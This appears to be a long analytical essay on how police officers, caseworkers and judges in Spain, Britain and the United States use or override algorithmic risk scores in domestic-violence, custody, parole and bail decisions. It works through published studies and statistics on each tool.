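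A specialist might also see the importance of a detail that the form records only as a yes. Eva Jaular lived in Liaño, in northern Spain. In 2021 her former boyfriend jabbed a knife into a sofa cushion next to her and said "look how well it sticks". Six weeks later he killed her and their 11-month-old daughter. VioGén had rated her risk as low. The form can record a threat or a weapon, but not how a man makes the threat. The Star found the incident in a police report. If that report reached the officer who assessed her, the officer had a good reason to raise the level.

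### Custody officers and the HART model in Durham

Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, asked officers for their own forecasts without showing them the machine's, which is close to what Ujué Agudo recommends. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted people under arrest into three groups. High risk meant that the model predicted a serious offence within two years, moderate risk a less serious one, and low risk none. Each of the model's 509 decision trees voted for one group, and the group with the most votes became the forecast. Durham designed HART for a programme called Checkpoint (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022, *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*). Suspects at moderate risk could complete four months of tailored help instead of facing charges.

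In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, Urwin (2016) compared the officers' forecasts with the model's for 888 custody events in autumn 2016. The table gives the share of events with each combination of officer and model forecasts.

| | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: high | 1.6% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
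| Model: moderate | 3.5% | 39.9% | 13.3% | 56.6% |
| Model: low | 1.4% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 28.3% |
| Total | 6.4% | 63.5% | 30.1% | 100% |

Officers and the model agreed in 56% of cases. That is less than it sounds, because both put most people in the moderate group. If they had sorted people independently but in the same proportions, they would have agreed by chance in

(0.151 × 0.064) + (0.566 × 0.635) + (0.283 × 0.301) ≈ 0.454

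or 45% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

(0.562 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) ≈ 0.20

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Officers disagreed with the model most often when it forecast high risk, agreeing only about one time in ten. Urwin suggests that officers avoided both high and low forecasts because a mistake there has serious consequences for a future victim or for the suspect. The model also accounts for part of the gap, because Durham chose to have it put too many people in the high group rather than too few. Officers did not always make a forecast. Urwin reports problems with the computer interface and officers' reluctance to take on another task, and warns that they may have skipped the kinds of case they found uncomfortable.

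*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports preliminary results from Geoffrey Barnes, who developed HART with the force. Barnes followed people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017 for two years. The model was right 53.8% of the time and officers 52.2%. The difference was larger for low-risk forecasts, which were right 78.8% of the time when the model made them and 66.5% when officers did. For a force that worries most about false negatives, the difference in low-risk forecasts matters more than the small overall difference.

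Thompson also writes that HART had identified 89.8% of those who came back for a serious offence as high risk, against 81.2% for officers. That is hard to reconcile with Urwin's figures. The officers in her study put only 6.4% of people in the high group, and in her test on arrests from 2013 the model identified 53% of those who went on to commit a serious offence. The higher percentages may describe how often forecasts were right about whether someone was high risk or not, which is easier because most people are not.

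Custody officers were nearly as accurate as a model built from more than 100,000 custody events, although the two often disagreed about individuals. If they make different mistakes, a combined forecast might be more accurate than either alone. In one of Urwin's case studies, 454 of the model's 509 decision trees classified a suspect as low risk. Police later arrested the suspect for rape, but took no further action. The model used only Durham's own records, whereas an officer could have searched national police databases, which held intelligence on the suspect, a fuller criminal history and warning markers. But neither Urwin nor Barnes measured what officers did after seeing a forecast, so their results can't show whether officers would have used this information or deferred to the model.

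Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. According to Thompson, the force could not justify the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements. He does not mention a replacement. In 2022, Zilka and colleagues still described HART as in use, though they warned that police might have stopped using some of the tools on their list.

### The DASH checklist, where officers set the grade

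In England and Wales, most forces assess domestic abuse with a checklist called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence), which chief officers endorsed in 2009. The first officer at the scene asks the victim 27 questions, follows up on the answers and grades the risk as standard, medium or high. No formula sets the grade, so the officer has no score to defer to. If professional judgement were enough to correct what a formula misses, these grades should be fairly good.

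The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, summarises an analysis of 16,203 domestic abuse cases with 1,917 repeat attacks. The DASH assessment had not identified the perpetrator as high risk in 1,702 of those attacks, or 89%. How bad that is depends on how many cases officers graded high, since an officer who picked 11% of cases at random would also have missed about 89% of the attacks. As with VioGén, the figure leaves out any attacks that police prevented. The centre adds that machine learning models using criminal history could have identified up to 1,234 of the missed attacks, but any model can find more attacks by flagging more people.

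A form can also go wrong before anyone sets a grade. For *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023) analysed all 118,512 DASH assessments that one English force made between March 2018 and April 2021. They wanted to know how far the recorded answers depended on which of more than 3,000 officers had asked the questions. Their measure was the intraclass correlation, which for yes-or-no answers usually takes the form

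ICC = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where σ² is the variance between officers in their tendency to record a yes. Myhill and colleagues treat 0.05 as a small-to-medium effect and 0.1 as a large one. As an illustration of 0.1, take a question to which a typical officer records a yes in 30% of cases. An officer one standard deviation above the average would record a yes in 44% of similar cases, and an officer one standard deviation below it in 19%.

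The effect was strongest for questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for physical injuries. Differences between officers' cases may explain some of the effect, because an officer who works nights in a town centre meets different victims from one who works days in a village. But those differences should also affect injuries, where the effect was weakest. Myhill and colleagues say that interviews and about 580 hours of observation with officers in six forces also support the finding. They cite an earlier review of three forces that found officers focused too much on physical assault and injury when they judged risk.

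Research in Practice's *Policing, child protection and domestic violence and abuse* describes a related problem: officers with a lot of information tend to judge risk from a few factors, including the victim's fear, the number of incidents, whether they are escalating, and alcohol and drugs. These factors are sensible to consider, but a woman whose partner controls her money and phone may not stand out on any of them.

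Something similar probably happens with VioGén. The formula gives the same weight to the same mark, whoever enters it, but it can't correct for an officer who rarely gets women to talk about controlling behaviour. Two women in similar situations can therefore get different risk levels. Practice may not help much, at least in England, because the average officer in Myhill's data completed only 38.5 assessments in a little over three years, or about one a month.

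In 2022 the College of Policing recommended that forces switch from DASH to another checklist, DARA. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes DARA as the better predictor but reports that 20 of 39 British forces still used DASH in August 2025. Changing the questions may reduce the officer effect, but officers will still be asking them. Amber Leeson found the DASH/DARA assessment lacking when she used it as an officer and now studies it for a doctorate, according to Police Professional's *Former police officer to research domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025). Her research should be more useful than one officer's impression.

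### What police in Britain say about risk tools

Kearney and colleagues interviewed 40 practitioners at Police Scotland, in a study summarised by Jorgensen and colleagues. The practitioners were averse to predictive risk assessment and worried that a growing reliance on data would erode community policing. This counts against the idea that police are naturally inclined to let a machine decide. But an officer who dislikes a tool may still accept every risk level it gives if accepting is quicker.

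Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day. Small mixed groups discussed 13 possible uses of AI in policing, with particular attention to racial bias. Three groups thought that, in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, police could use tools that predict who will become a victim. Two groups thought police should not use them at all, and one gave no rating. All four groups that rated tools for predicting reoffending said police should not use them.

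Groups that accepted tools for victims saw them as a "second voice" that might reduce an officer's bias. They wanted officers to remain fully accountable for the decision, and some feared that officers would rely on the tool too much. Participants were also sceptical of proposals that promise a human check without explaining how it would work. When they discussed software that reviews body-camera footage, some worried that supervisors might lack the resources to look at the footage properly and would rely on the software instead. A sergeant with a queue of risk assessments to check would be in the same position.

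Officers and community representatives gave the ratings together, and the organisers recruited mainly through people already working on racial bias, so the ratings do not represent police opinion. They also concern what police should use, and an officer's opinion in a workshop is weak evidence of how that officer uses scores on duty.

### Child-welfare staff who needed a supervisor's approval

There is little field research on how police supervisors check risk scores. The best evidence comes from child welfare, immigration detention and parole in the United States, where the staff and the decisions differ from those in police triage.

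In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will later be removed from home is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

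Some time after the launch, the county discovered that certain database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screen had sometimes shown a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had decided in 11,802 reports. Researchers rarely get to study real errors like these, because no ethics board would let them show staff false scores about children at risk.

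Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but they chose different ones. Among cases for which a correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. Workers did not always follow the tool, however. They investigated 66% of the cases it labelled mandatory, and only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They closed the other 43% of the mislabelled cases, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval.

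Staff did even better when the score was too low, and they needed no approval to raise a case. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the cases they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra attention seems to have gone to families who needed it.

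These figures do not show that workers noticed a fault. Workers had heard the call and could see the records, so they may have made the same judgement they would have made without a score. The result for the children is the same either way, and it is good evidence against deference. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly measured error against the score the model would have given without the fault, so they cannot say how well workers caught cases the model would have misjudged anyway.

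De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the workers' access to the original records and their experience of making these decisions before the tool existed both helped. They ask whether staff hired later would do as well. This question matters in Spain, where most officers learned the job with VioGén already in place. Spanish officers also have less information that is independent of the score. In Allegheny, the score came from records and the worker also had the phone call, so each source could reveal something missing from the other. VioGén's score comes largely from the officer's own answers, so it tends to miss the same things the officer does.

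### Immigration officers whose supervisors backed the tool

Supervisors had the opposite effect in American immigration detention. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a tool that assesses danger and flight risk to help them decide whether to detain or release people facing deportation. Before 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On that day, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

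In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The people under arrest had not suddenly become more dangerous, so officers who assessed each case for themselves should have overridden the tool far more often than before. They overrode it only slightly more often, and supervisors reacted by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release, which in effect protected the tool's recommendation from correction.

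Before the change, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. They followed the tool mainly when it matched the agency's preference for detention. Hausman suggests that this may be because ICE officers lack independence, since they answer to superiors and judges who set bail do not. Police officers also answer to superiors, so when commanders are short of patrols, officers might readily accept a "low" score and hesitate to raise it, whatever they think of the formula.

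Hausman also concludes that a software change can in effect change policy without many people noticing. His data can't separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of simultaneous changes to the flight-risk scores. But the finding is relevant to the revision of VioGén's indicators. If Spanish officers follow the new levels as readily as the old ones, a small shift in the cut-offs would move protection from some women to others across the country, without any officer having chosen to do so.

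### Parole officers who changed the level

The third study concerns the effect of overrides. In Georgia, a formula scores people on parole from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 lead to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision. Parole officers can override the formula and move a person to a higher or lower level. The working paper *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off.

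Officers kept the recommended level for 6,157 of them, or 74%. The paper is inconsistent about the rest. Its summary table lists 1,254 increases and 941 reductions, but its breakdown by supervision level gives 941 increases and 1,254 reductions. The averages in the summary table only work out with 941 increases, so its labels are probably the wrong way round. On those numbers, more than half of the officers' disagreements were in the direction that VioGén blocks. Had Georgia allowed only increases, the acceptance rate would have been 89% with no change in what officers thought. (Disagreement is also likely to be commonest next to a cut-off, so the rate for all cases was probably higher than 74%.)

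Of the people whom officers moved up to stricter supervision, 55% were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those whose level officers did not change. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that moving people up reduced rearrests by 5 to 8 percentage points. Moving people down made no clear difference to new arrests. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion works, because the stricter supervision they chose reduced offending and the lighter supervision did no harm.

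The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the paper suggests, though the conclusion may be right. Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were randomly assigned to officers, but the officers then chose which parolees to move up, and the main analysis compares those parolees with the rest. They argue that the true benefit is probably larger than their estimate because officers pick riskier people for stricter supervision. But the parolees who were moved up were slightly older and had fewer earlier felony and drug arrests, though more convictions for violence. Even without stricter supervision, they may have been less likely than the others to be rearrested for any offense, which is the outcome the paper measures. A better test would compare everyone assigned to officers who often raise the supervision level with everyone assigned to officers who rarely do.

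If the benefit is real, it came from the closer supervision that followed the override. A Spanish officer who raises a woman's risk level from low to medium can expect a similar benefit only if somebody is available to carry out the patrols.

### How approval catches errors or discourages overrides

A required approval gives a second person a chance to notice a mistake. It also gives the first person a reason not to ask. Suppose an officer believes with probability p that a level is wrong. Let B be the value she places on correcting it, a the chance that her superior will agree, and c the cost of asking, in time and perhaps in reputation. She will ask only if

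p × a × B > c

With B = 10, c = 1 and a superior who always agrees, she asks whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of an error. If the superior agrees one time in four, she asks only when she thinks that chance is above 40%. Some of the doubts she then keeps to herself are mistaken, so the rule has prevented bad overrides, but others are correct and never recorded in the file.

This helps explain why supervisor approval seems to have worked differently in the two agencies. Allegheny's supervisors evidently approved many requests to close a case, so staff had reason to ask. ICE's supervisors overruled more releases just when officers had begun to disagree with the tool more often, which would discourage officers from disagreeing with it. Neither study measured what staff expected from their supervisors, so this explanation is an interpretation.

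Which decisions need approval also matters. Allegheny's workers needed permission to do less than the score called for, but not to do more. In VioGén, officers can raise a level without permission but cannot lower one at all. A police force that wanted to save patrols could require a commander to sign off on every increase, but officers would then keep to themselves some of their doubts about women with low scores, which are the doubts the force most needs to hear. A commander who complains about every extra patrol could have the same effect without a signature rule.

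Zilka and colleagues describe a tool that Kent Police use for minor assaults and public order offences outside the home. An officer answers eight questions, and the tool recommends investigating the case, closing it for now, or having a supervisor review it. This lets the officer get a second opinion without having to disagree with anyone. A similar rule for domestic violence could send a supervisor the low-risk cases that have many "not known" answers or a recording nobody has played.

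Random checks would find mistakes that no such rule covers. If Seville's 20 new cases a day followed the national mix of levels, 16 or 17 would be rated low risk. Rereading one in twenty of those would mean less than one file a day, or about 300 a year, enough for Curto to see whether certain officers almost never record controlling behaviour. The reviewer should read the woman's statement before looking at the level, and should be free to phone her.

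## How judges use risk scores across many cases

Researchers can't tell from one refusal whether a judge deferred to a risk score, because she might have ruled the same way without it. They could tell from hundreds of rulings if they compared what judges did in similar cases with different scores. The closest evidence from Spain comes from the Basque Country, where the police send a score to court in every case. American researchers have studied the question much more extensively, though mostly in decisions about jail.

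### Points and cut-offs on the Basque scale

The Basque police have used the EPV-R scale since 2010 and an earlier version, the EPV, since 2007. Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues (2010), in *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja*, published all 20 questions with their points, so anyone who has the answers can recalculate a score. Eleven questions are worth three points each, six are worth two and three are worth one:

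11 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 48

A total of 0 to 9 is low risk, 10 to 23 moderate and 24 to 48 high. The police seem to have added a level between moderate and the top level, because Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector, described four levels to AlgorithmWatch. As with VioGén, officers can raise the level but not lower it. Fernandez said that they normally do raise it, but his force doesn't record how often. If he is right, they change the level far more often than officers using VioGén, who are usually said to accept it in 95% of cases.

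Risk levels can separate women who report the same violence and group together women whose scores are far apart. Suppose that a woman's partner is intensely jealous (3 points), uses violence that could injure her (2), does so in front of the children (2) and has recently harassed her (2). Her total is 9, so her risk is low. A second woman gives the same account but was born abroad, which adds one point and makes her risk moderate. A third woman, whose partner has also threatened to kill her and used a weapon to do it, might have 20 points, which is also moderate.

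The scale's one point for foreign origin is hard to justify from the developers' own figures. Echeburúa and colleagues based each question's points on how closely its answers correlated with the rest of the scale in 450 cases from 2008. The correlation was 0.000 for foreign origin and 0.027 for a recent separation. They kept both questions, at one point each, because they thought the 20 items made psychological sense together. A separation could still make later violence more likely despite its low correlation, but the study did not follow the couples to find out.

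Missing answers are a common problem. Echeburúa and colleagues had to exclude 1,412 cases, about three in four, because officers had left part of the form blank. Under the revised rules, a score is valid if the officer has answered at least 12 questions, including six of the eleven that carry three points. A conversion table then fills the gaps, on the assumption that the missing answers would have resembled the others.

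For example, an officer records three yes answers and three no answers to the three-point questions, leaves the other five three-point questions blank, and marks the rest of the form no. The answers add up to 9 points, but the table raises the score to 18 to allow for the blanks, which makes the level moderate. If the woman had answered no to those five questions, the level would have been low. The adjustment is a sensible precaution for the police because a short interview does not automatically produce a low level. It does not help a woman who is too frightened to talk if the officer writes "no" instead of leaving a blank.

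### What the judge receives

Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022) report in *Judging the algorithm* that Basque judges get the result of the scale, but not the answers behind it or the number of questions the officer left blank. The judges have also received too little training in the scale and no warning about its reliability. The judge the researchers interviewed had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what a score was based on.

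That judge is probably García Marcos, the study's third author. He spent 14 years as an examining judge in the region, and the study's main example matches a case he described to AlgorithmWatch, in which he granted an order to a stalked woman whom the scale had rated low risk. His account is well informed, but he is only one judge, and because he went on to co-write a critical study of the tool, he is unlikely to be typical of the judges who use it.

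The scale could rate that case low because recent harassment and breach of a restraining order share a single question, worth 2 points out of 48. A man can watch a woman's home from a bench and ring her bell at night for weeks, and the scale adds no more points unless he also threatens her, hits her or does something else on the list. In that case, García Marcos could see how the harassment was affecting the woman and her daughter.

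Outside the Basque Country, Spanish judges receive a VioGén report that lists every answer, but the weights are secret. Basque judges can look up the weights but don't see the answers, so a judge can't object that the officer called the man "very jealous" on thin evidence, even though she has just heard him speak. The police could easily fix this by attaching the completed form.

The score can affect a hearing even when the judge doesn't trust it. According to Valdivia and colleagues, a defence lawyer will use a low result to argue that no measures are needed, whatever the other evidence. A judge who disagrees with the police then has to explain why, without knowing why they reached their result. The pressure to justify her disagreement could influence her even if she has no automation bias.

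Valdivia and colleagues point out that the scale compares men already reported to the police, so a "low" result means low for that group. A judge might misread it as almost no risk. The share of cases rated low also differs between places. In the 2008 sample, 36% of cases were low on the original cut-offs, while about 84% of VioGén's active cases are low today. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers new reports and the second covers cases at every stage, but a judge who moved from Madrid to Bilbao would need to know about the difference.

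A judge who doubts the police score can ask a forensic doctor for a second opinion. A protocol from the Ministerio de Justicia calls for the doctor to apply EPV-R after a clinical interview. In the Basque Country, where the police also use EPV-R, the second opinion may rest partly on the same scale. The doctor could correct a wrong answer, but any weakness in the scale's questions or points would affect both assessments. Agreement between them should therefore reassure the judge less than agreement between separate methods.

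### The scale's error rates

The best-known criticism of the Basque scale is that it misses half the severe cases. The figure comes from the original EPV, which gave each question one point and treated a total of 10 or more as high risk. Valdivia and colleagues reproduce the developers' results for 1,081 reported men.

| | Scored 10 or more | Scored below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe violence | 129 | 140 | 269 |
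| Less severe violence | 151 | 661 | 812 |

The scale classified 73% of the men correctly. Labelling nobody severe would have been correct for 812 of the 1,081 men, or 75%. Valdivia and colleagues warn that accuracy is misleading when one group is so much larger than the other, and they worry that a judge who hears that the tool is "accurate" won't know this.

They suggest a lower cut-off might be better. At 6 points instead of 10, the scale would have picked out 83% of the severe cases, or about 224, along with about 444 of the less severe ones. Compared with the 10-point cut-off, that is 95 more severe cases and 293 more false alarms, or roughly three false alarms for each extra severe case. This may be worthwhile for police deciding whom to phone. A judge might reasonably want a different cut-off because she would be restricting the liberty of some of those men, but the scale uses the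 same cut-off for both.

AlgorithmWatch overstates the result when it writes that the algorithm rated about half of the high-risk cases as low. The 140 men scored below the threshold for high risk, and many of them would have been rated moderate. The figure also doesn't apply to EPV-R, whose developers did not publish error rates when they revised the points.

A deeper problem with using these numbers in court is that the developers were testing whether the scale could recognise severe violence that had already happened, and some of its questions are about that same violence. They counted a case as severe if the man had already killed or tried to kill his partner, used a weapon or dangerous object, or caused injuries. The 140 therefore can't be read as women who were scored low and later suffered serious harm. Valdivia and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any studies compare the scores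 with later violence, so the judge doesn't know how often a "low" score turns out to be wrong, and probably nobody else does either.

### How often Spanish courts grant orders

The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, counts requests for protection orders and the courts' decisions on them. Courts granted 69% of requests from April to June 2026, according to the Council's latest national figures, reported in Europa Press' *Las denuncias por violencia de género suben un 9,8%* (2026). This is almost the same as the 71% that Magro Servet reported in 2021.

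Regional rates vary much more. The table adds figures from three 2026 Europa Press articles: *Las denuncias por violencia de género en Madrid aumentan un 25%*, *Castilla y León registra la segunda tasa más baja del país* and *Aumentan un 20% las víctimas de violencia de género en Euskadi*. The national count for 2025 is from infoLibre's *Suben las denuncias por violencia de género pero bajan las órdenes* (2026).

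| Courts | Period | Requests | Granted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Spain | 2025 | 47,944 | 32,840 | 68% |
| All Spain | April–June 2026 | 12,143 | 8,389 | 69% |
| Madrid | April–June 2026 | 1,636 | 772 | 47% |
| Castilla y León | April–June 2026 | 499 | 369 | 74% |
| Basque Country | 2025 | 1,692 | 1,080 | 64% |

None of these counts gives the police risk level. They do make it unlikely that courts refuse protection whenever the level is low. Let m be the share of requests from women rated medium or above. Even if courts granted every one of those, the share of low-rated women who got an order would have to be at least

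(0.69 − m) / (1 − m)

to reach the national total. If the women who ask for orders had the same mix of levels as VioGén's active cases, m would be about 0.165 and courts would be granting at least 63% of the requests from low-rated women. They are probably at higher risk than that. With m at 0.4, the minimum is still 48%. (Some requests reach a court without any police score, and the national total includes regions that don't use VioGén, so these are rough figures.)

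This fits what María del Carmen Gutiérrez, the Málaga judge, said about granting orders to women with low scores. The risk level could still decide doubtful cases, as seems to have happened in González Escarramán's.

Madrid and Castilla y León use the same VioGén formula, yet a woman who asks for a protection order is far more likely to get one in Castilla y León. Weaker cases in Madrid may not explain the difference. Madrid's courts receive only about 19 requests for every 100 victims, compared with 33.5 in Castilla y León, and if women in Madrid asked only when the danger was greatest, one would expect judges there to grant a larger share of requests. Local habits among judges, prosecutors and lawyers may well matter more than the score.

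Decisions made under time pressure don't show a clear pattern either. García Marcos told AlgorithmWatch that judges on duty sometimes have to decide within an hour, when they might be most inclined to rely on a score. Nationally, duty courts granted 76% of requests in spring 2026 and the specialised courts 68%, but in the Basque Country in 2025, duty courts granted 55% and the specialised courts 67%.

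### How to link the level to the ruling

Valdivia and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had examined how the Basque scale affects judges. The criminologist Juan José Medina said much the same about VioGén in 2025. The scores and rulings needed for a study already exist in police and court files.

Researchers could test whether judges defer to the risk level by comparing women just below a cut-off with women just above it. Women with 9 and 10 points on the Basque scale are in much the same danger, but the first group is rated low risk and the second moderate. If judges granted orders to 55% of the first group and 70% of the second, while the rate hardly changed between 8 and 9 points or between 10 and 11, that would be good evidence of deference, because one point can't justify that much difference. Comparing all women rated low with all women rated moderate would not work, because those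 rated moderate usually have stronger evidence of danger, so judges would grant them more orders even if they never looked at the level.

Officers could bias the comparison if they look for one more point when they are worried about a woman with 9. The women with 10 would then include some whom an experienced officer thought were in danger. Researchers could check for this by counting the cases at each score and looking for unusually few 9s and unusually many 10s. Researchers would also need the score that the formula produced, before anyone raised the risk level by hand.

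The Basque Country may have too few cases to give a quick answer. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in grant rates, researchers would need about 360 requests on each side of the cut-off. Basque courts receive about 1,700 a year, spread over 49 possible scores. VioGén would suit the study better because it has many more cases and its judges see the risk level but not the total score. The comparison would cover only women near the cut-off, so it couldn't show how judges treat a woman who scores zero because she was too scared to answer.

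### American judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Most research on judges and risk scores is about pretrial release in the United States. The judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and often whether he must pay to be released. The score estimates whether he will miss court or be arrested again, usually from recorded facts such as his age, charges and criminal history. A Spanish judge instead decides whether to restrict a man's movements to protect a particular woman, using a score that depends heavily on what that woman told the police.

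Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature, along with studies of sentencing and parole, without analysing new data. They found studies through targeted searches, references in other papers and their own knowledge of the field, and they acknowledge that others might have chosen different studies. They conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much.

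Some of the strongest evidence on how judges use risk scores comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses nine facts about a defendant. Judges saw the PSA in a randomly chosen group of the trial's 1,891 cases and decided the rest without it, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the tool. Imai and colleagues published the first analysis in 2023, and an overlapping group, Ben-Michael and colleagues, published another in 2025.

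Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But they made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see it, both in releasing people who went on to offend and in being too strict with people who wouldn't have offended. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

Judges might have made most of the same choices without the tool, so the 70% figure, like VioGén's 95%, doesn't show how much the tool influenced decisions. The comparison of mistakes is more informative, but it can't rule out a small effect. If the researchers split the cases evenly and about 30% ended badly, the margin of error on a simple difference between the groups would be about four percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed a reduction of two bad outcomes per hundred cases, which would be enough to make the tool worth having.

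Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions judges made alone. Following the recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' own decisions did. Judges in that court would have made more mistakes if they had followed every recommendation, so their departures from the tool in 30% of cases are not a sign that anything was wrong.

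Older studies suggest larger effects but are less reliable. In 2019 Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of what happened when courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. With a tool, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. If 40% of people would have gone to jail without a tool, 37% lower odds would bring that down to about 30%. That seems more than a small reduction, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places that adopt a risk tool often want to jail fewer people anyway, and may change other things at the same time.

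### Sentencing in Virginia

It is harder to tell whether a judge disagrees with a risk score in sentencing than in protection order cases. A sentencing judge may accept that a burglar is unlikely to reoffend and still send him to prison because she thinks he deserves it. A protection order isn't meant to punish, so a Spanish judge who departs from the score more likely disagrees about the danger, or about whether the evidence shows an offence.

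Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 that recommended keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often overrode it. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool implied. Black offenders got longer sentences than the tool implied, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take as a possible sign of bias against them.

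The judges seem to be using the tool selectively. Some of this may be defensible, because a judge can have good reasons unrelated to the risk of reoffending for keeping a man with a job and a family out of prison, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep people out of prison, fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. They had to assume that people whom judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If the judges had noticed dangers that the tool missed, reoffending would have risen more than estimated.

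The tool's influence in Virginia fell over time. Juan José López Ossorio describes the opposite pattern with VioGén, where officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust it. Both could be right, because an officer has to take an extra step to change a VioGén level, whereas a judge has to write a sentence anyway and can stop paying attention to the recommendation.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the frequent overrides and the falling influence as evidence against automation bias. Both are evidence that judges don't always follow these tools, but they don't show that judges notice when a particular score is wrong. A judge could override 30% of recommendations for poor reasons and still accept a bad one when she was tired and the file contained little information. American judges also often choose between several sources of advice, so when they override a tool they may be deferring to someone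 else.

There is some evidence that judges base bail decisions on only a few factors. Ebbesen and Konecni found in 1975 that judges setting bail said they weighed many factors but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost entirely. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in the records of two British courts. If Spanish judges work the same way, the risk level is an obvious candidate for one of the two factors, because it is short, official and already in the file. The prosecutor's position is another. A study of Spanish rulings would need to record both, or it might mistake the prosecutor's influence for the score's.

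### Which judges improve on a score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with the predictions of an algorithm they had built. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use the people lenient judges released to get some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

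"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with lower-risk defendants facing serious ones. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These are the best simulated results, and no real judge used the algorithm.

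The current charge seems to have distracted judges from the rest of the record. A judge in a protection order hearing could similarly give too much weight to a bruise or to its absence. Formulas can also overrate what is easiest to see. In García Marcos's case, the scale gave more weight to physical violence, but the judge was not misled by this.

Rambachan reanalysed the same cases with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where they made those mistakes would have improved outcomes. The effect of replacing every judge's decisions was less clear and depended on how much one minds jailing people unnecessarily.

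Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked which judges do better than a tool when they override it. They studied 62 judges who saw a risk score, again using random assignment. Some of the judges outperformed the algorithm. The researchers then collected details that the algorithm didn't use from the case reports, and tested whether those details helped explain the judges' decisions.

Judges who did better than the algorithm and judges who did worse both used information that the score left out. The better judges used information that was relevant. They were much less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

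The pattern comes from 62 judges and may not hold elsewhere. Still, it gives training a clearer aim than telling judges to be critical of algorithms. A Spanish judge needs to know what the form leaves out and which of those omissions predict further violence. Attempted strangulation is a good example of one that does, until the Interior Ministry revises the form. "She seemed calm" may be a poor predictor, like the out-of-state address, because a woman can be calm for many reasons.

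Like police officers, Spanish judges would need to find out how their decisions turned out. The courts could send each judge a yearly list of the orders she refused, with any new complaints from the same women, including those that went to another court.

### Blame for refusing and blame for releasing

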